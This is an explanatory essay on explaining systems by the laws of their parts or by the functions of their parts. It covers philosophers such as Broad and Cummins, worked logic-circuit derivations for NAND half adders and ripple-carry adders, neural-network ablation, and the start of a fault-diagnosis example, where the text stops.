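# Explaining what a system does by the functions of its parts or by the laws of its parts

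## The two ways of explaining a system made of parts

There are two common ways to explain what a machine or an organ does from its parts. One is to say what each part is for. For example, the heart pumps blood and the kidneys clean it. The other is to work out what the whole must do from how each part behaves by itself and how the parts connect. An engineer who has never seen a particular machine can sometimes do this with a drawing of it and a physics book.

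Philosophers of science have argued about these two kinds of explanation since at least the 1920s, first over living things and later over the mind. Electronics engineers use both every day. The debate has come up again with artificial neural networks, because a researcher can read every number inside a network and still not know how it performs its task.

### Terms, with a clock as the example

A *composite system* is a system made of parts whose outputs feed other parts. The gearing behind a clock face is a small example. In one possible arrangement, the minute hand's axle carries a 12-tooth wheel, which drives a 36-tooth wheel. A 10-tooth wheel on the same axle as the 36-tooth wheel drives a 40-tooth wheel, which carries the hour hand. We can treat each pair of meshed wheels as one part, whose input is the turning of the driving wheel and whose output is the turning of the driven wheel.

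A *component law* is the rule a part follows whatever its connections. People learn it by studying the part alone or in other systems. For meshed wheels, the driven wheel turns the opposite way, at the driver's speed multiplied by the driver's teeth and divided by its own. That holds in clocks and in cement mixers. The *wiring* is the list of which outputs feed which inputs. Here it has a single entry, since the two middle wheels share an axle and turn together. The *input-output law* is the rule that gives the whole system's output for every input, and for the gearing it comes out of a multiplication:

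speed of hour hand = (−12/36) × (−10/40) × speed of minute hand = 1/12 × speed of minute hand

The minus signs stand for reversals of direction, and they cancel, so both hands go round the same way. *Explanation by derivation* means working out the input-output law from the component laws and the wiring, as in this calculation. The calculation contains nothing about hours or telling the time.

A clockmaker would probably explain the same wheels differently, by saying that the gearing slows the hour hand to one turn for every twelve of the minute hand, and that the second pair of wheels also makes the hour hand turn clockwise again. Each of these is a *function ascription*, a statement of what a part does for the system that contains it. *Explanation by function* explains what a system does by ascribing functions to its parts and describing how they are organised. The clockmaker's explanation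 is easier to remember, but nobody could work out the tooth counts from it, because pairs with ratios of 1 to 2 and 1 to 6 would have worked equally well.

In digital electronics, inputs and outputs take only two values, written 0 and 1, and the basic parts are *logic gates*. A *truth table* lists the output for every combination of inputs. For a single gate, the truth table is the component law. The four gates below have two inputs each. A fifth gate, NOT, has one input and reverses it.

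| Input A | Input B | AND | OR | NAND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A truth table can also state the input-output law of a whole circuit, but this is practical only for circuits with few inputs, because each extra input doubles the number of rows. A circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers has 64 inputs. Its table would need about 18 billion billion rows, so people describe the circuit by saying that it adds.

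### Broad's ideal of deduction

In the early twentieth century, mechanists held that physics and chemistry could account for living bodies, and vitalists denied it. The English philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, thought that neither camp had made its claim clear, and tried to state what a mechanist would have to show. He called a theory of a whole mechanistic if one could, at least in theory, deduce the whole's behaviour from its structure and from how its components behave in isolation or in other, simpler wholes. A clock is the plainest case, because someone who has never seen one can predict what it will do from a description of its construction and a knowledge of springs and moving bodies gained from studying other things.

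Broad also described a much stricter ideal, "Pure Mechanism", with one kind of stuff, one kind of change, one law for how pairs of particles interact and one rule for combining the results. Gravitating particles come close to it. But explanation by derivation does not have to meet this ideal, and it can start from parts at whatever level the explainer chooses. A biologist, for example, can take the laws of chemistry as given and ask only whether the behaviour of a living body follows from them.

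Broad argued that explaining a system by the laws of its parts always requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and how their separate behaviours combine. Suppose one tap alone delivers 3 litres a minute into a tank and another alone delivers 5. Together they may not deliver 8. If both draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. Electronic parts can also change one another's behaviour in this way. If one tap runs hot and the other cold, each may run at its usual rate and the total may still differ from 8, because the volume changes when hot and cold water mix. Similarly, the rule for adding two forces at an angle comes from experiment, and studying either force by itself would not reveal it.

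So any prediction that seems to come from the parts alone also relies on the unstated assumption that a rule of combination, which people found by examining other wholes, applies to this one. With gears and logic gates, it is easy to miss the assumption that whatever leaves one part reaches the next unchanged, and that joining two parts does not change the law of either.

Broad's example of a failed deduction was silver chloride. As far as anyone knew in 1925, nobody could deduce its properties by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds, however thoroughly, so a chemist had to examine a sample. Broad still held that the compound obeyed a law. The same elements in the same arrangement always produce the same properties, so the parts do determine the whole, but the law connecting them is not an instance of a more general one. The behaviour is *emergent* if the deduction is impossible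 in principle. In Broad's notation, parts A, B and C in a relation R have a property that nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of A, B and C alone or in wholes of any other form.

Scientists would then need extra laws linking each level of organisation to the one below, which Broad called "trans-ordinal", and could discover each law only after meeting an example of the higher level. The sciences would form a hierarchy instead of being branches of a single science. But research would go on much as before, because a trans-ordinal law is as good for prediction and control as any other, and chemistry had made great advances without deducing the properties of compounds from lower-level laws.

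The American philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that emergence so described rests on a confusion. *Emergence and materialist theories of sentience* (Swartz, 1975) recounts his argument that only statements, not properties, can imply one another, so whether a property is deducible depends on which theory supplies the premises. "Water is translucent" does not follow from premises that never mention translucency, but that is a fact about logic, not about water. Swartz accepted the point after repairing its logic, but thought Nagel had dismissed the emergentists too easily. Developments in chemistry have partly supported Nagel. Quantum mechanics was only taking shape when Broad wrote, and physicists have since derived a good deal about chemical bonds from it.

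Machines were never the disputed case, for Broad or anyone else. The practical worry is that the mathematics may be too hard for any human being. Broad set this aside as trivial by imagining a "mathematical archangel" able to do any calculation. People who study a chip or a neural network lack that ability, so the length of the derivation matters a great deal to them.

Broad regarded explanation by purpose as compatible with deduction. We can explain a watch's parts by saying "what each part is for", and the watch's behaviour also follows from the arrangement of its parts and from general laws. Purposes also help us investigate an unfamiliar machine. We can watch it run, guess what it is for, and predict from the guess how the unseen parts are likely to fit together. If the predictions hold up, the guess was probably right.

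### What a function explains

Nagel and another philosopher of science, Carl Hempel, asked what exactly someone explains by saying that the heart has the function of circulating the blood. They took the answer to be the presence of the heart. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the trouble this leads to. Applied to the heart, Hempel's version of the argument runs roughly:

1. This animal is working properly in its normal setting.
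2. It works properly only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. So it has a heart.

The conclusion does not follow, since something else might be moving the blood. Changing the third line to say that the blood would circulate *only* if the animal had a heart makes the argument valid, but the line is then false, because surgeons have kept animals alive with artificial pumps. Hempel saw this dilemma. Nagel accepted the stronger premise and defended it with the example of chlorophyll, which as far as anyone knows is necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins replied that the function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet in a healthy person the right kidney could manage without it.

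The pump is a *functional equivalent* of the heart, a different thing that does the same job. Since different things can do that job, one can deduce from circulation at most that something circulates the blood. Cummins thought the more serious underlying fault was that what a heart does is not among the causes of its being there. Deducing the heart's presence from circulation would therefore not explain it, just as one can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow without explaining the height.

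Things that people make look like an exception. "Because its shadow shows the time" is a good answer to why a sundial has an upright pointer. According to Cummins, this is because it gives the maker's reason for putting the pointer there. If the pointer were instead a piece of a ruined building that had happened to fall on a mosaic, and villagers had told the time by it ever since, it would have the same function, but that function would not explain why it was there.

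Cummins denied that natural selection can take the place of the maker in explaining why a structure is there. He argued that mutation puts a structure into an organism's inherited plan regardless of what the structure does, and that selection only eliminates bad plans. This argument is open to doubt because selection also determines which plans remain to mutate further.

Cummins proposed instead that functions explain a capacity of the system that contains the part. Saying that the heart pumps helps explain how blood gets around the body, regardless of the history of hearts. Cummins then distinguished two strategies for explaining why a thing behaves in a characteristic way.

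The *subsumption strategy* explains a behaviour as an instance of a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they are less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes up on them with a force equal to the weight of the water they displace, which is greater than their own weight. None of the laws involved applies only to floating objects.

The *analytical strategy* breaks a capacity down into other, usually simpler capacities, which produce the original one when exercised in an organised way. An assembly line can build a car because each station can do one small task and the tasks follow in a set order. Cummins called this order the "program", meaning anything one could write out as a flow chart. It is the analytical strategy that makes talk of functions appropriate, and Cummins put the connection into a schema. In slightly plainer words:

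> The function of x in s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A properly explains s's capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

For example, x could be the heart, s the circulatory system, φ pumping, and ψ carrying food and oxygen around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but the analysis of transport does not use the noise, so making noise is not a function of the heart relative to that analysis. A worker on a line that makes two products may have one function relative to the first and a different one relative to the second. A kidney can have a function even if the body could do without it, because the schema does not require a part to be indispensable.

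An obvious objection is that this makes it too easy for something to count as a function. The circulatory system produces a continual throbbing sound, and the heart's beat explains it, so the heart would seem to have the function of throbbing. Cummins answered that analyses differ in how much they explain. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, and when much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. In the heart example, one throb explains another, and the organisation explains almost nothing. Cummins admitted that there is no sharp line here. That seems tolerable for a chip that solves equations by switching voltages, because its analysis meets all three criteria well.

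### Laws, predictions and understanding

Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, drew a related distinction between styles of explanation to argue that the science of the mind need not look like mathematical physics. Winther (2006), in *Parts and theories in compositional biology*, describes two of these styles. In the "derivational-nomological" style, common in mechanics and optics, a scientist explains one equation by deriving it from others. In the "systematic" style, a scientist explains an ability of a whole by the abilities and organisation of its interacting parts. Haugeland held that only the systematic style bears directly on cognitive psychology. Winther similarly sorts explanations in biology into law-based and part-based, and notes that some work, such as Stuart Kauffman's on gene networks, is both.

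The explanation of Broad's clock also involves both laws and parts, because it derives the clock's behavior from laws about its parts. So the contrast between laws and parts is not quite the same as the contrast between derivation and function, and arguments against explaining by laws do not automatically count against derivation.

*"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (Cummins 2000) goes further than the 1975 paper and denies that bringing something under a law explains it at all. On this view, a psychologist who cites the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's mouth changes the consonant a listener hears, has only named what needs explaining. Cummins called such regularities *laws in situ*, meaning laws that hold of a special kind of system because of its makeup and organisation. The one-to-twelve ratio of the clock hands is a law in situ, and so is the truth table of a gate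 when the gate is treated as a system of transistors. But Cummins wanted laws in situ explained by the constitution and organisation of the system, and a derivation from component laws and wiring does that.

People can predict what a system does without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also possible. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. The mechanics of a falling leaf are well understood, but its path is practically impossible to predict. A complete table of a system's inputs and outputs gives perfect predictions but, like a tide table, does not explain how the system works.

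Such a table also can't settle which functional analysis is right. Cummins imagined two multiplying machines, one that uses the method children learn at school and one that adds a number to itself repeatedly. They always give the same answers, but their timing differs because the second takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. A third machine could use the school method and delay its answers to match the second machine's timing. An account of how a system does something can therefore get every output right but describe how a different system works.

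The steps of a task also need not correspond to parts of the system that performs it. A person multiplies 27 by 32 by working out 2 times 7 and other small calculations, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain has the job of multiplying 2 by 7. In *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, Atkinson (1998) distinguishes three easily confused projects: splitting a task of the whole system into subtasks of the whole system, working out what jobs its components do, and finding out what the components physically are. The boundaries between components defined by their jobs need not match the physical boundaries. Cummins required a functional analysis to end in capacities that the system's physical makeup accounts for. Whether an analysis that stops earlier explains anything is still in dispute.

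### Where the two explanations overlap

One of Cummins's main examples of functional analysis was the schematic diagram in electronics. Each symbol stands for any object with a certain capacity, and the lines show how the objects connect. The capacity of a resistor is to pass a current equal to the voltage across it divided by its resistance. This is a component law, which anyone can check on a bench with a battery and a meter. An engineer can use such laws and the wiring to derive the device's behaviour from the same diagram that Cummins counted as a functional analysis.

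The two explanations therefore share a good deal of material, and the word "capacity" does not distinguish them. They differ in whether the description of a part refers to the whole. A resistor is still "a resistor of 10,000 ohms" when it is in a drawer, but it is "the resistor that sets the volume" only inside the radio. *Marr's Three Levels* makes the general point that the functional properties of a part depend on its context as well as on what the part is like in itself. Similarly, an AND gate follows its truth table anywhere, but it produces the carry in a sum only if the rest of the circuit is doing addition. People who write programs to find faults in circuits make it a rule to keep the two kinds of description separate.

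We can also ascribe a function to something that sometimes fails to perform it, whereas a derivation uses component laws that include the errors. *Marr's Three Levels* gives the example of an adder that goes wrong only on enormous numbers. We would happily call it an adder, but we probably would not if it failed on anything above 7, and there may be no general rule for where to draw the line.

### Neural networks as composite systems

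An artificial neural network is a composite system whose parts do arithmetic. The basic part is the *neuron*. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a *weight*, and adds up the results along with a constant, the bias. It then puts the sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b,

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

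The *activation* is the number the neuron puts out for a given input. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are usually arranged in *layers*, with each layer taking its inputs from the activations of the layer before it. The weighted sum and f are the component law. The weights serve as the wiring because they specify which neuron feeds which and how strongly, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection. Language models also contain other kinds of parts, with equally explicit formulas.

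A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1, a bias of −1, and the choice of f just described gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. It therefore matches the truth table of an AND gate. But inputs of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.4, and the truth table covers only 0s and 1s. The formula is correct for all these inputs, but whether it is fair to call the neuron an AND gate depends on whether the rest of the network ever sends it numbers other than 0 and 1.

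For a network, then, we have everything a derivation requires. A computer that runs the network on some input is carrying out the derivation for that input. Substituting each neuron's formula into the next would give the entire input-output law as a single expression, which in a large model would contain billions of weights. A training program sets these weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over many examples to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Cummins recognized early that someone can train a network to do a task that nobody knows how to program, and afterwards have little idea how the network does it.

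Training also complicates the older question of why a part is present. Cummins argued that, in evolution, mutations occur without regard to what a structure does, but the usual training methods change each weight according to its effect on the error in the output. So a neuron's usefulness is probably one cause of its weights, though knowing this would not tell us what the neuron does.

Researchers look for the functions of a network's parts. A common method is *ablation*, in which they remove or neutralise a part, for instance by fixing a neuron's activation at zero or at its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. If the network can no longer do some task, the part mattered for that task, although the experiment does not show what the part contributed. If the network can still do the task, another part may be compensating, as one kidney does when the other is removed. Researchers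 call a subset of the network's parts and connections a *circuit* when they believe it produces a particular behaviour. The term comes from electronics, where it usually means everything on the board, but in a neural network the researcher has to decide what to leave out.

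## A half adder built from five NAND gates

We can list every gate and connection in a small logic circuit, so both kinds of explanation can start from complete information. A *half adder*, which adds two binary digits, is a convenient first case because addition is familiar. In binary, 0 + 0 = 00, 0 + 1 = 01 and 1 + 1 = 10, so the answer needs two digits. The right-hand digit is the *sum*, and the left-hand digit is the *carry*, which goes into the next column in a longer addition. The adder is called "half" because it has no third input for a carry from the column to its right.

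An engineer can make a half adder from five NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the inputs are a and b, the wiring is:

- N1 = NAND(a, b)
- N2 = NAND(a, N1)
- N3 = NAND(b, N1)
- sum = NAND(N2, N3)
- carry = NAND(N1, N1)

Each name stands both for a gate and for its output. Both inputs of the carry gate come from N1.

### Deriving what the circuit computes

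For inputs of 0 and 1, the component law of a NAND gate is NAND(x, y) = 1 − xy. We can also replace any square by the number itself, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Substituting one gate into the next then gives:

- N1 = 1 − ab
- N2 = 1 − a(1 − ab) = 1 − a + ab
- N3 = 1 − b(1 − ab) = 1 − b + ab
- sum = 1 − (1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab) = a + b − 2ab
- carry = 1 − (1 − ab)² = ab

The expression a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the sum is a XOR b. The expression ab equals 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the carry is a AND b. Working through the four rows of the truth table gate by gate gives the same result.

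| a | b | N1 | N2 | N3 | sum | carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is a complete explanation by derivation, and it doesn't use the concept of addition. To see that the circuit adds, we have to read the two outputs as a binary number, in which the carry counts double. Then 2 × carry + sum = 2ab + a + b − 2ab = a + b. The wiring doesn't determine that the carry counts double. Someone who didn't know binary numbers could derive the correct input-output law without noticing that it was addition.

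### What each gate is for

We can also explain the circuit by function. N1 detects when both inputs are 1, and outputs 0 only then. The carry gate inverts N1's output to give the carry. N2 outputs 0 only when a alone is 1, and N3 outputs 0 only when b alone is 1. The sum gate outputs 1 if either N2 or N3 outputs 0, so the sum is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

All five NAND gates obey the same component law, but each has a different function. The carry gate, for example, acts as a NOT gate because its two inputs are always equal.

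N1 has two functions. It supplies the carry digit in reversed form, and it makes the sum digit 0 when both inputs are 1. If N1 always output 1, N2 and N3 would reverse a and b, and the sum output would be a OR b, which is wrong only for 1 + 1. The two functions do not conflict, and neither do those of Cummins's worker on a line that makes two products.

A part can also lose a function without changing. Suppose an engineer uses the circuit only as an XOR gate and leaves the carry output unconnected. N1 then loses its function of helping to produce the carry, though it behaves exactly as before. The engineer could instead add a sixth gate so that the sum and the carry each had their own copy of N1. Each copy would then have one function, and the truth table would stay the same.

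In the five-gate version, the functional units overlap. Four gates make up the XOR, two make up the AND, and N1 belongs to both. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) shows that two gates, an XOR and an AND, are enough if an engineer may use any gate with two inputs. "One part gives the sum and another gives the carry" describes that circuit exactly, but the five-gate circuit only loosely. The two circuits are functionally equivalent, so someone who knew only that a machine contained a half adder could not tell which one it had.

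### How much information the table and the wiring hold

We can measure the information in each description in bits. One bit settles a choice between two possibilities, and k bits settle a choice among 2ᵏ. The half adder's truth table has four rows with two outputs each, so it holds 8 bits.

The wiring contains more information than the table. If each gate can take its inputs from the circuit's two inputs and any earlier gate, and the last two gates supply the outputs, there are two possible signals for each input of the first gate, three for each input of the second, and so on up to six for the fifth. That gives (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² = 720² = 518,400 possible wirings, and specifying one takes about 19 bits. Some of these wirings differ only in the order of a gate's two inputs, which doesn't affect a NAND gate's output. Counting those as the same leaves 56,700 wirings, or about 16 bits, which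 is still twice as much as the table.

If we only want to know the half adder's outputs, using the table takes less work, but we cannot recover the wiring from it. Only 256 tables are possible for two inputs and two outputs, so a great many wirings must share a table with others.

The comparison is very different for a circuit that adds two 32-digit numbers. Its table has 2⁶⁴ rows with 33 output digits each, or about 600 billion billion bits. To count the wiring, we need a *full adder*, which adds one digit from each number and a carry from the right. A full adder can be built from nine NAND gates. Four compute the XOR of a and b, as in the half adder, and another four combine the result with the incoming carry in the same way. The ninth gate takes its inputs from the two gates that correspond to N1, and outputs the new carry.

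In a *ripple-carry adder*, each full adder's carry feeds the next full adder to the left. Nothing carries into the rightmost column, so a half adder is enough there, according to University of Maryland lecture notes. The whole circuit therefore needs 31 full adders of nine NAND gates each and one half adder of five, or 284 gates in all. The first gate can take its inputs from 64 signals and the last from 347. Counted as before, the wiring takes about 4,300 bits, and specifying which gates supply the outputs takes fewer than 300 more. The total is under 5,000 bits, roughly the amount needed to store 600 letters of plain text at 8 bits a letter.

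Lai and Muroga (1979), in *Minimum Parallel Binary Adders with NOR (NAND) Gates*, found adders for any number of digits that use fewer gates than a chain of full adders, and proved that no smaller ones exist. (A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0.) They also proved that the smallest adders must still be chains of modules, although many kinds of module are possible. When any two-input gates are allowed, Goncharov and colleagues give the minimum for n-digit numbers as 5n − 3 gates, or 157 for 32 digits. A chain of one half adder and 31 full adders achieves this minimum.

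### From one column to any number of columns

A derivation from the list of 284 gates gives only the law of a 32-digit adder. For a 64-digit adder, we would need a new list and a new derivation. The functional explanation "each stage adds one column and passes the carry to the next" covers adders of every width. The idea is much older than electronics, and Goncharov and colleagues trace the column-by-column procedure to John Napier's *Rabdologiae* of 1617.

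We can turn that explanation into a proof. Number the columns from 0, starting at the right. In column i, call the two digits aᵢ and bᵢ, the incoming carry cᵢ, the sum sᵢ and the outgoing carry cᵢ₊₁. A full adder obeys

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Now multiply each column's equation by 2ⁱ, which is what a digit in that column is worth, and add up all the equations. Each carry between two columns appears once on the left and once on the right with the same multiplier, so it cancels. Nothing carries into column 0. If A and B are the two numbers, S is the number that the sum outputs spell, and there are n columns, what remains is

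A + B = S + 2ⁿcₙ

This is also a derivation, and it holds for every n. But it starts from the law of a stage and a rule for chaining stages, so someone first has to see that the gates fall into stages. That information is not in a *netlist*, a file that lists every gate and connection in a circuit but not the purpose of any group of gates. The functional explanation suggested how to group the gates, and the derivation then proved that the grouping works for any width.

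The same functional explanation can be false of another adder that always gives the right answers. Ripple-carry adders are slow because a carry may have to travel through every stage. If one full adder takes time T, n of them take nT, according to the University of Maryland calculation. *Digital Electronics* (2020), a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides, considers designing the adder directly from its truth table, with only two layers of gates. This would be fast but is not feasible for wide adders, because the table is too large and the gates would need more inputs than any available gate has.

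The practical alternative is to work out some of the carries separately. A column generates a carry if both its digits are 1 and kills any incoming carry if both are 0. Otherwise it sends the incoming carry on. For a block of four columns, a few extra gates can work out two signals in advance:

- G is 1 if a carry arises inside the block and gets out of it.
- P is 1 if the block would let an incoming carry through.

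The carry out of the block is then G OR (P AND the incoming carry), so a carry can skip four columns at a time. Someone who explained the circuit as each stage passing the carry to the next would predict every output correctly but expect the adder to be slower than it is.

The smallest circuits can also use signals that do not correspond to any step of the school method. Adding five single digits with two full adders and a half adder takes 12 gates of freely chosen types, but Goncharov and colleagues show a circuit that takes 11, which is the minimum. It saves a gate because one block passes the next block one carry and the XOR of the two carries, instead of both carries. For sixteen digits, the same change reduces the total from 63 gates to 59. An investigator who looked for a wire for each carry in these circuits would not find them all.

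### The same voltages with 0 and 1 exchanged

In an electronic gate, the 0s and 1s are voltages. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, but the opposite reading is just as consistent. The table below gives the half adder's behaviour in voltages and then in digits under each reading. Inputs appear in the order a, b and outputs in the order sum, carry.

| Input voltages | Output voltages | High read as 1 | Low read as 1 |
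|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| low, high | high, low | 0, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 0 → 0, 1 |
| high, low | high, low | 1, 0 → 1, 0 | 0, 1 → 0, 1 |
| high, high | low, high | 1, 1 → 0, 1 | 0, 0 → 1, 0 |

When low counts as 1, the sum output is 1 if the inputs are equal, which is XNOR. The carry output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. Each NAND gate is now a NOR gate. If the carry still counts as 2, the two outputs together give a + b + 1, the sum of the inputs plus one.

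A full adder computes the same thing under both readings, because reversing all its inputs reverses both its outputs. In the 32-digit adder, switching to the reversed reading changes only what the half adder at the right-hand end computes, and the whole circuit then computes A + B + 1.

Two functions are *duals* if exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other, as with AND and OR or XOR and XNOR. A function is *self-dual* if the exchange leaves it unchanged. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) hold that when two readings of a device's physical behaviour give different functions, it is indeterminate which function the device computes. They credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with an example of this kind from about 1950.

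Self-dual functions are rare. Only four of the sixteen functions of two inputs are self-dual, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. One in 65,536 functions of five inputs is self-dual. Fresco and colleagues use this sort of count to argue that indeterminacy becomes more common as the number of inputs grows. That is true of functions picked at random, but engineers don't pick them that way. The full adder, one of the basic building blocks of digital circuits, is self-dual.

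### What could settle which function a device computes

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a mere change of notation than exchanging 0 and 1. It uses gates that respond to three levels of voltage. Gate P outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low one if both are low, and a medium one otherwise. Gate Q outputs a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low one if both are low, and a medium one otherwise.

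Suppose P and Q receive the same two inputs. If medium and low voltages both count as 0, P is an AND gate and Q is an XOR gate, so together they form a half adder. If medium and high both count as 1, P and Q are both OR gates. Only the medium voltage is counted differently, since high is 1 and low is 0 in both cases. The voltages are compatible with more than one function but rule out most, and Shagrir does not claim that any object can compute anything we like.

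Shagrir argues from this that what a system computes depends partly on *content*, meaning what its states stand for. Imagine a second machine that is a half adder but could not serve as a pair of OR gates. While people use both machines to add, we count them as computing the same thing. If people then start using the P and Q machine for a task that needs two OR gates, we no longer count them as computing the same thing. The machine's voltages allow more than one function, so something else must determine which one it computes, and Shagrir concludes that content does. Some changes of content leave the computation the same, such as letting 0 and 1 stand for apples and oranges, but it matters whether a medium voltage stands for the same thing as a low one.

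This argument seems convincing up to the last step. Something outside the gates has to settle how to group the voltages, but it need not be what the voltages represent. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's system carries out several computations and holds that the context determines which of them explains the most. Suppose P's output drives a motor that starts only at a high voltage. Medium and low voltages both leave the motor off, so we have a reason to group them together, whether or not they represent anything.

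The motor gives us no reason to choose a function over its dual. "The motor runs exactly when both switches are on" uses AND, and "the motor stays off exactly when at least one switch is off" uses OR, but each sentence implies the other. There is probably no further fact to discover. For the half adder, the choice matters in practice because people type in numbers and read off an answer. The machine adds correctly if high stands for 1 on the keys and the display, but every answer is too large by one if low stands for 1.

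Biologists also face this problem, and they have no keyboard or designer to consult. Locusts have a neuron that responds to approaching objects and usually triggers an escape. Fresco and colleagues argue that we can describe the neuron's cell body equally well as adding or as multiplying, because adding the logarithms of two numbers amounts to multiplying the numbers. They do not consider this a defect in the science. A researcher who prefers one description needs an additional reason, and may find it by studying the neighbouring parts of the nervous system.

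Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, holds instead that physical behaviour alone fixes what a device computes. Dewhurst agrees that we cannot tell from voltages whether a gate is an AND gate or an OR gate. But we can tell it apart from its mirror image, a gate that outputs a high voltage when at least one input is high, because the two would behave differently in the same machine. On this view, the table of voltages is the computation, and whether to call it AND is a separate question about logic. The half adder therefore performs one computation, which people can use as XOR and AND or as XNOR and OR. A derivation in voltages would give that table without requiring us to choose a reading, but "this gate produces the carry" makes sense only after we have chosen one.

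Dewhurst acknowledges that, on this view, an adder with two-level gates and an adder with three-level gates would not be computationally equivalent, even if both added in the same way. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and one that works by water pressure would not compute the same function either, nor would two electrical AND gates that run at different voltages. This seems a serious problem, since the algebra at the start of this section applies to anything that behaves like a NAND gate, whatever it is made of. Physical devices always differ in some way, so in the extreme case no two of them would compute the same thing. As one remedy, Dewhurst considers letting specialists decide which physical differences matter, as cardiovascular specialists do when they treat two people's circulatory systems as the same kind.

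## Finding the fault in a broken circuit

Every gate in the half adder worked, but when a part of a circuit breaks, the circuit no longer follows its input-output law, and someone has to find which part to replace. From the 1970s on, artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs to do this for electronic equipment. Several of these programs used the wiring and the component laws, without a list of faults repairers had seen before. To write them, the researchers had to decide how much they could assume about the rest of the machine when describing a part.

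### Describing a part without assuming that the whole works

In 1982, de Kleer and Brown of Xerox described ENVISION, a program that predicts how a device responds to a small disturbance. It takes a list of the device's parts and connections and looks up the laws of those parts in a library used for all devices, whether electrical, thermal or hydraulic. It represents quantities such as pressure and voltage only as rising, falling or steady.

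De Kleer and Brown worried that people who know what a device does might accidentally write the answer into their descriptions of its parts. The program would then seem to derive the device's behaviour when the descriptions already contained most of it. Their remedy was the *no-function-in-structure principle*. *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics* (Brown and de Kleer, 1984) states that the laws of the parts "may not presume the functioning of the whole".

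Their example is a light switch. Current flows through it only if the switch is closed and there is a voltage to drive the current. A simpler description, that current flows when the switch is on and does not flow when it is off, assumes that the rest of the circuit is working. It is true of the switches in most offices but false of two switches in series, because no current flows through a closed switch while the other one is open. A repairer who relied on the simpler description would blame the switch whenever a lamp stayed dark with the switch on, even if the battery was flat.

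The principle also gives some confidence about untested devices. Engineers can build an unlimited number of devices from a small stock of parts, and de Kleer and Brown could check their program on only some of them. If the laws contain nothing peculiar to those devices, the program is more likely to work on the others. The law of one part also must not mention another specific part, because that part might be missing from the next device.

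### Behaviour and function in engineering

Kuipers (1984), in *Commonsense Reasoning about Causality*, distinguished a device's behaviour from the functions of its parts, using the example of a boiler with a steam-release valve. The boiler's behaviour is that its pressure stays below a certain limit, while the valve's function is to prevent an explosion. A boiler with a working valve does not explode, so describing the valve's function requires mentioning an event that is not part of the boiler's behaviour.

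If we deleted the valve from the description of the structure, we could derive that the boiler's pressure would pass the limit. But Kuipers held that the valve's function also involves the design process, in which someone added the valve to prevent this. We can't derive that from the structure.

Kuipers complained that engineers often write "function" when they mean behaviour. For example, de Kleer and Williams (1987) wrote in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* that their method uses the "structure and function of the individual components", meaning the wiring and the component laws. Chittaro and colleagues (1994) note in *Putting Functional Knowledge on Firmer Ground* that others use the word for a system's purpose or intended use. An engineer who claims to reason from function may therefore be working only from component laws.

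### Three multipliers and two adders

Researchers on fault-finding have used one small circuit so often that de Kleer and Williams captioned their drawing of it "A familiar circuit". It has five inputs, A to E, and two outputs, F and G:

- M1 multiplies A by C and outputs X.
- M2 multiplies B by D and outputs Y.
- M3 multiplies C by E and outputs Z.
- A1 adds X and Y and outputs F.
- A2 adds Y and Z and outputs G.

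Suppose A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Each multiplier should output 6, so F and G should both be 12. A repairer measures them and finds that G is 12 but F is 10.

If A1, M1 and M2 were all working, F would be 12, so at least one of them is broken. This makes {A1, M1, M2} a *conflict set*, which is a set of parts that cannot all be working.

The correct reading at G leads to another conflict set. Suppose M3 and A2 are working. Then Z is 6, and because G is 12, Y must be 12 − 6 = 6, whether or not M2 is working. If M1 and A1 are also working, X is 6 and F must be 12. But F is 10, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict set. This argument uses the adder A2's law backwards, to get one input from the output and the other input.

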